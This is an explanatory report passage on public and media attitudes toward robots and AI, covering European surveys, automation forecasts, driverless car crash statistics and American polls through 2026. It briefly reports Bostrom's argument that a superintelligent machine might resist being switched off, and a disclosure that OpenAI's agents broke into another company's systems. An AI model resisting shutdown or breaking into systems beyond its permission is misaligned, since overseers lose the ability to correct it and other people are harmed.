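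Press coverage and public opinion differed in tone. In 2017, when newspapers still leaned towards optimism, a Pew survey found that American adults were about twice as likely to express worry as enthusiasm about machines taking over many human jobs. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) used word lists to score news articles about robots from 2011 to 2018 and tweets from 2018, then sorted each collection into groups by tone. The news articles formed only neutral and positive groups, but a tenth of the tweets formed a clearly negative one. Word lists are a crude measure, and people who tweet about robots don't represent the general public, but the difference is a reason not to treat newspapers as a substitute for polls.

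### Three surveys of Europeans

In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys of March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, in which interviewers questioned 80,396 people in 27 countries face to face. Three questions measured general approval by asking whether people had a positive view of robots, whether they thought robots were good for society, and whether they thought robots were necessary for jobs too hard or dangerous for people. Each answer scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 9. Separate questions, also scored from 0 to 9, asked how comfortable people would feel with robots in particular roles.

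| Average score (0–9) | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General approval of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| A robot caring for elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

With samples this large, even trivial changes pass the usual tests of statistical significance, so Gnambs and Appel concentrated on the size of the change. They used a measure called d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores around the average. For general approval the standard deviation was about 1.93, so

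d = (5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93 ≈ −0.21

For robots at work, the same calculation gives −0.30. If opinions had not changed, a person picked at random from the 2012 survey would be more favourable than one picked at random from the 2017 survey half the time. A d of −0.21 raises that to about 56%, and −0.30 to about 58%, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Most of the disagreement about robots was therefore between people interviewed in the same year. But opinions rarely move much, and Gnambs and Appel point out that experiments designed to change people's attitudes produce an average d of about 0.22.

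General approval of robots was still well above the midpoint of 4.5 in 2017. Comfort with a robot at work fell below the midpoint, and comfort with robot surgery, robot care and driverless cars had never been above it. Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly (d = 0.09), so the decline did not extend to every use of robots. Much of the decline in general approval came from countries that had been keen on robots. Approval fell in Sweden (d = −0.41) and Denmark (d = −0.28) but hardly changed in Italy and Portugal. Swedish and Danish approval was still well above the European average in 2017.

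The three surveys questioned different people, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. The wording of the questions may also have changed. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) compares its 2024 results with 2017 answers about "robots and Artificial Intelligence", whereas the 2014 survey had asked about robots. If the 2017 interviewers added AI to the general questions, the extra words may have caused some of the later fall. This problem is less likely to affect the question about having a robot assist you at work, which showed the largest fall.

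### Does worry grow as robots come closer?

Gnambs and Appel suggest that robots create an approach-avoidance conflict, in which the same thing both attracts and repels people. According to this theory, the attraction is stronger while the thing is far away, but the repulsion grows faster as it gets nearer. A robot that might help at work one day sounds useful, but people think harder about their wages once their employer has ordered it. Asimov's robot Speedy faced a similar conflict, as his fear of the danger grew with every step towards the pool.

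The rival view is that experience with robots reassures people. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) reports that in 2014, 82% of Europeans who had used a robot viewed robots positively, compared with 60% of those who had not. But between 2012 and 2014, the share of Europeans who viewed robots positively fell from 70% to 64%, even though the share who had used a robot rose from one in eight to one in seven.

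These figures look like a defeat for the view that experience reassures, but the change in use was too small to test it. Even if using a robot were the whole reason for the 22-point gap, an increase in users of about 1.8 percentage points would raise overall approval by only

0.018 × 22 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Another factor could easily have outweighed that. The gap is also ambiguous, because people who already like robots are more likely to buy one.

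How close a technology is to public use doesn't fully explain the results either. Driverless cars were much closer to it in 2017 than in 2014, but people had become slightly more comfortable with them. The theory fits the workplace best, where robots could take people's jobs. In *Fear of robots at work* (2017), Dekker, Salomons and van der Waal analysed the answers of 11,206 people in 20 countries from the 2012 survey. They found more fear among those whose economic position robots were more likely to harm.

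### Jobs, forecasts and the economy

The best-known forecast of job losses came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at the University of Oxford in September 2013. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation (a probability above 70%), perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they first judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a program to relate those judgements to nine features of each job, such as the need for originality, persuasion or nimble fingers, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

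Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear. They also treated everyone in an occupation alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of the tasks that individual workers performed and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk. Suppose there are 1,000 bookkeepers whose occupation is rated 90% automatable. Frey and Osborne's method would count all 1,000 as at high risk. If 700 of them also spend much of the week calming clients, a count based on tasks might include only the other 300.

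The smaller figure never became as famous, and people tended to state forecasts with more certainty as they repeated them. For example, Gnambs and Appel first report critics' view that up to a fifth of the world's workers could lose their jobs to robots by 2030, and later write that about a fifth of all jobs "is projected to be replaced".

The timing only partly supports the idea that such forecasts turned Europeans against robots at work. Frey and Osborne published their forecast fifteen months before the December 2014 survey, but about 90% of the fall in comfort with robots at work came after that survey. The forecast may have taken time to spread. Gnambs and Appel suspect that increased media attention to automation caused the later fall. This would fit the growing pessimism about work in the *New York Times*, but they did not measure European coverage.

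Belief that robots take jobs also changed very little. According to Robohub, 70% of Europeans agreed in both 2012 and 2014 that robots steal people's jobs. The European Commission's later figures imply 72% in 2017, on the question that included AI. A two-point rise is too small to explain the large fall in comfort with robots at work. More probably, people who had long believed that robots took other people's jobs began to think about their own. Agreement had fallen to 66% by 2024, even as AI advanced.

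The economy is an even less likely explanation. Alarm about automation faded in the mid-1960s as jobs returned, but between the 2012 and 2017 surveys, unemployment in the European Union fell from about 10% to about 8% while comfort with robots at work declined. Gnambs and Appel found slightly more favourable views of robots in countries with higher unemployment. But Dekker and colleagues, using only the 2012 survey, found some evidence that people in countries with worse economic conditions were more afraid of robots. The two analyses used different questions and sets of countries, and neither supports a simple link between recessions and fear of robots.

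### Deep learning, superintelligence and bias

Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on many examples, made AI much better at recognising speech and images. Fast and Horvitz mention its revival as one of two developments that preceded the rise in coverage, though they call the cause of the rise unclear. Deep learning's best-known successes came later. In 2012 a deep-learning program won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. These successes came too late to have started the rise, but they may help explain why it continued. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* that the number of articles in five newspapers grew especially fast from 2016.

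The other development was a front-page story about the 2009 AAAI panel, which had been sceptical about a large-scale loss of control. An article about scientists debating the loss of human control still counts as a mention of that fear, whatever the scientists concluded. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article of this kind as an example of the trend.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made a much fuller case for the fear of losing control in his book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist attempts to switch it off, because it could not reach the goal if switched off. This extends Wiener's warning about purpose to a machine that can plan against interference. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, eventually signed by thousands of people including many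 AI researchers, that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The letter was fairly hopeful, but two of its signers, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, had given much starker warnings in 2014. A 2015 *New York Times* article explained the dangers of AI by listing the two men's worries. Advocates therefore probably helped to spread the fear, though it had begun to rise several years before Bostrom's book.

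Biased algorithms raised a different concern. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again. Among those who did not, the program had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph made errors on up to 35% of darker-skinned women but on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. These programs were out of control in the sense that they did harm that their owners had not noticed and outsiders had to discover, although the owners could still switch them off.

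Fast and Horvitz could not have measured concern about bias well, because their list of fears, which drew on the AAAI panel's work, had no entry for it, and their articles ended within weeks of ProPublica's investigation. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles discussing ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in the first eight and a half months of 2018, or from about 10 articles to 38. Most of these articles raised privacy, misuse or some other problem only in general terms. Several scandals unrelated to bias also broke in 2018, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, so the rise has no single cause.

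*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles from liberal and conservative American outlets, provides better evidence about bias. The liberal outlets were more hostile to AI, apparently because they worried more that it would magnify social bias. Coverage also became more negative after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, so concern about AI can rise after an event unrelated to it. The murder made people more alert to social bias, which researchers had already found in some AI systems.

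### The wave of ethics guidelines, 2016 to 2019

Professional concern is recorded in ethics guidelines. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found that 88% dated from after 2016. Companies and government bodies had each produced more than a fifth of the 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68 and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all of them.

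The number of guidelines shows that institutions had come to think they needed a position on AI ethics, but not how many engineers were worried, because one committee can write a code for a company of 100,000 people. Institutions also had different motives for publishing them. Google published its principles in June 2018 after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and the protest is good evidence of concern among staff. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group, complained that the group had turned its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, into milder "critical concerns". He called the result "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies were encouraging debates about ethics to put off binding laws.

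The 84 guideline documents mostly dealt with problems that existing systems already had, so they captured little of the longer-term worry that machines might escape human control. Newspapers were giving that worry more space than before, and some professionals shared it. Javaheri and colleagues cite a survey in which AI experts put the chance that superintelligent machines would turn out badly for humanity at about one in three.

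It is also unclear whether written principles changed what engineers did. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software developers and students a series of ethical dilemmas from their work. Those who had first read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, did not decide noticeably differently from those who hadn't. Laws can do more, because regulators can enforce them. In April 2021 the European Commission, drawing partly on its expert group's guidelines, proposed an AI Act that would ban a few uses and allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the worst violations.

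## Driverless cars since 2018 and the comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars allow a more direct numerical test of the claim that harm is rare than any other robots now in use. American companies must report their crashes to the government, and one operator, Alphabet's Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have travelled. Waymo says its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be over the same distance. Two earlier programmes, at Uber and Cruise, each never recovered from a single crash.

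### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software did:

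1. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each change of class made it discard the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was going.
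2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a bicycle in the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.
3. When the delay ended, the car was still heading for her. Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

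Police found that the car could slow at about 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and it had about 22 metres left when the software identified the danger. Even with a 0.3-second braking delay, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39.

The driving system reported no fault during the trip. It was under control in the sense that it followed its specification, but the specification did not cover people crossing mid-block.

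The employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it and looked up only a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

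The NTSB also blamed Uber, which had switched off Volvo's automatic braking during tests and cut the crew from two people to one. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had no effective plan for keeping them attentive, a problem the Patriot crews had faced too.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that before the fatal crash, Uber's 40 or so cars in Tempe had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, most of them minor. These were warnings, but Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, so state officials had no figures that might have raised concern.

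### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. With nobody inside to stop it, the car pulled over to the kerb, as it would after an ordinary crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

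California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said Cruise had shown its officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some meetings, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging.

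Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and two months later it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and corrected the software fault with an update. The omission did more lasting damage, because a company's crash figures are useful only if its reports are complete, and regulators now had a reason to doubt everything else Cruise had told them.

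### How to compare crash rates

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. At first the rule covered any physical contact, but in June 2025 the agency raised the threshold closer to the one for reporting a crash to the police. It does not require companies to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

Researchers divide the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles driven, then compare this rate with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same places. Crashes are easily confused with crashed cars. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed cars, and a company's records usually contain only its own car. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

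Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its published rates and reductions imply these totals:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
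| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

These counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. For serious crashes, the calculation is:

expected = 0.214 per million miles × 271.3 million miles ≈ 58

ratio = 3 / 58 ≈ 0.05

Waymo may have been lucky, because three is a small number of crashes. If its true average over that distance were 0.62 serious crashes, it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time, and if the average were 8.77, it would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.01 to 0.15. So Waymo's rate of serious crashes is very probably at least 85% below the human rate, if the counts and the benchmark are right.

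Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the ratio would rise to 8/58, or 0.14, which would still be a large reduction.

### Whether there are enough miles to compare deaths

Deaths are much harder to compare because human drivers rarely kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, demonstrating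 the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before companies put them on sale.

They assumed a fleet of test cars, whereas Waymo now runs about 4,000 cars as a commercial service. It was adding about 50 million miles a quarter by mid-2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so it must have passed 275 million miles in the summer. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos. In San Francisco in January 2025, a crash involving several cars and an empty Waymo killed one person. In Arizona that September, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In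 Dallas in August 2026, a crash involving several vehicles, including a Waymo, killed a pedestrian. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

A fair comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. In the cities and years that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Two of the three crashes that the Los Angeles Times describes happened within those miles. If Waymo were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance.

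The record on deaths is encouraging but not conclusive, and Waymo says its cars have not driven enough miles to test deaths separately. Its much stronger result for serious injuries is indirect evidence about deaths, since many fatal crashes are more severe versions of those that cause serious injuries. This evidence would be misleading only if driverless cars had some rare way of killing people that seldom caused lesser injuries.

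### An outside check

The best independent study comes from IIHS, which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these reportable crashes over 50 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

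Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it is based on two crashes, which are too few to draw a conclusion from.

The check was not completely independent. Waymo supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. But the mileage would have to be wrong by a factor of three to eliminate the difference. Insurance claims are another source of evidence, since claimants have a strong reason to report injuries. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

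Waymo advertises itself as more than ten times safer than the average human driver, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That fits the data on serious injuries but overstates the difference on broader measures. Waymo's cars are between five and six times safer for all injuries by the company's own figures, and about three times safer for police-reportable crashes by the IIHS's.

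### Which human drivers, on which roads

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put human drivers' injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes and for the crowded districts where its cars mostly drive, which have more crashes. IIHS used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. The two also cover different years and count Waymo's own injury crashes differently, at 0.31 per million miles for IIHS and 0.67 for Waymo. Waymo's rate is 76% below the human rate on the IIHS figures and 90% below it on Waymo's own. Comparing Waymo's higher count of its own crashes with the lower human rate is unfairly harsh, but it still puts Waymo 47% below human drivers.

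Some critics think the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", but nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace some of its present traffic, but it is too low a standard for a careful driver deciding whether to take one.

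Human drivers also have older cars. According to Infobae, critics suspect that comparing driverless cars with these mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The Swiss Re study tested this by comparing Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, and 92% fewer than all cars, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

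Easier roads explain some differences, but not most. Waymo and IIHS both left freeways out of the human figures, since Waymo had hardly driven on them. Night driving doesn't seem to favour Waymo, as 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. But Waymo's five cities get little or no snow, so its record is not evidence of how safely it drives on ice, and it isn't evidence about freeways either. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway trips in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix problems around construction sites, according to *Data*, a Tucson news report.

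Waymo also has an advantage in the comparison because many of its cars are empty. Nearly half of the 64 in the IIHS study had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This inflates the reduction in injuries, although putting fewer people in danger is also a real benefit. Airbags are a useful check because Waymo's open whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that opened an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

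Human drivers never report some minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction compared with human drivers shrinks from 82% to 74%. Comparison is nearly impossible for the smallest collisions, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

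Trends in the raw counts need the same caution. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Waymo's driving may have improved, but during that period NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts.

Waymo's cars can request help from people in an operations centre when they have trouble with a situation. The crash rates are still valid, but they measure the cars and their helpers together, as a passenger experiences them. They can't show how safely the cars would drive without the helpers, or with too few of them.

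### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

The other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be known, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox, owned by Amazon, had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is far fewer than Waymo's 186 in Los Angeles County alone, but Zoox's service is also much smaller.

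Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. In October 2026 it was extending its closing time there from 10 to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said it was working to keep the cars from running over pets in the dark. Tesla's cars use cameras but not lidar, the laser sensors that Waymo and Zoox use, so Waymo's results may not apply to them. In China, Baidu and other operators announce how many rides they give and how far their cars travel, but outsiders have no equivalent of the American crash reports to compare with those totals.

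Comparing the mix of crashes partly makes up for the missing mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a paper from October 2026, does this for every company that reports to NHTSA. The comparison can show that a certain type of crash makes up a larger share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but not which kind of driver crashes more often. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best automated cars have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this about the industry as a whole.

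### What the averages miss

A low crash rate can hide dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December to correct the software, though the district said an earlier update had failed to stop the violations. None of these cases appears in Waymo's injury figures because no car hit a child. In January 2026 a Waymo braked but still hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica at about 6 mph, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

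Recalls also show how a fleet can share one fault. In December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same truck. Both cars had the same software, which predicted the truck's path wrongly. Two human drivers would probably not have made the same mistake. Because such crashes aren't independent, the published confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Shared software also has an advantage, since one correction can improve every car, which isn't possible with human drivers.

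When a power cut hit much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out, but many sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars stood still and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. A stopped car appears safe in crash statistics even if it is blocking an ambulance. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already logged more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way.

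A driverless car can also cause a crash without being hit, by stopping in the wrong place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and most of the rest also involved mistakes by other drivers. But in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't ready for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

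Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something hits the Waymo, so it would leave out this crash even if it had happened on an ordinary street. The rule is consistent, because police data also leave out a human driver's car if it causes a crash without being touched. But the rule favours driverless cars if they stop in awkward places more often than people do, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

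### Safety and trust

Public trust has followed the crash figures only loosely. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after Herzberg's death. It fell to 55% by 2022, then rose to 68% in early 2023. It was 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025, when 13% said they would trust such a car.

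Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence. The surveys support this for Uber but not for Cruise. Fear jumped to 68% months before the Cruise crash and was slightly lower in the first survey after it. One possible reason for the jump is news about Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which many people call self-driving even though they need a person to supervise them.

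Someone who tells a pollster they distrust "self-driving cars" isn't necessarily wrong about Waymo. The question covers every company, including those that publish no mileage, and most respondents have never seen Waymo's figures or ridden in one of its cars. People who have the choice are often willing to try one, and Waymo now sells more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae. But riders are self-selected, so their number doesn't show that the wider public now trusts driverless cars.

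Some local disputes over robotaxis are about noise and local control, so better crash figures would not settle them. Residents of Santa Monica have blocked Waymo cars to protest noisy charging stations, and San Diego's council has asked California for power over when and how robotaxis operate in the city. Marni Von Wilpert, who chairs the council's public safety committee, complained that the city hadn't known when the cars were coming.

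## Public and professional concern since ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. It has no body and so isn't a robot, but since then polls, news coverage and open letters have mostly been about general-purpose AI of this kind. People still worry about robots too. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, a truck driver in Minnesota imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and then brings up *The Terminator*. Pollsters rarely ask about robots and chatbots in the same words, so it is unclear how much of the worry about chatbots shifted from robots and how much was new.

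### Pew's question from 2021 to 2026

Pew has asked Americans six times how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series:

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
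| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened in the seven and a half months after December 2022. Pew changed the wording of its question after 2021, but the responses in December 2022 were nearly the same as in 2021, so the new wording can't explain the jump.

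Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Among people over 30, concern rose mainly in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, it kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, according to *Pew*, Gabriel Tynes's news article on the series.

It may also hide stronger feelings, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 and has since become frightened or furious gives Pew the same answer. Other pollsters have found such changes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of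 Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Familiarity with chatbots does not seem to have reassured people much. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who use them grew from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while concern stayed the same. Something else may have raised concern over the same period and offset any calming effect.

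### What the wording changes

In all five surveys that Roser compared, more people were negative about AI than positive, whether or not the survey offered a middle answer. When Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults in October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good.

Surveys agree less on trends in concern than on its level. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's series has no such dip. The two questions may measure different things, since a person can think AI has done little harm so far and still worry about its increased use.

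Survey results on AI fears depend most on wording when the question is about AI wiping out humanity. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In November and December 2025, YouGov conducted a survey for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asking nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears. Job losses were the most common fear, at 64%, and an AI that goes rogue and destroys civilisation was the least common, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

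The months between the two polls probably explain little of the difference. As early as July 2023, three in four voters in a YouGov poll thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). People asked about one danger can simply agree that it is worrying, whereas people given a list have to weigh it against others. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, which is fair as long as "risk" includes very small risks. A person who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned.

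### The polls of autumn 2026

The September polls followed alarming news about AI. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into another company's systems in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. The British firm Public First began polling Americans for *Politico* the next day, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of the month.

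| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Public First | same | Pause AI development to reduce the risks? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
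| Reuters/Ipsos | same | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University | same | Which is the greater concern? | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% autonomous agents doing harm |

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority were worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

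"Very few" is hard to reconcile with the 48% who told Public First that they wanted a pause, but a pause sounds temporary. When Quinnipiac offered four policies, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Most Americans therefore want AI development to slow down, but the number who want a halt depends on how long it seems likely to last.

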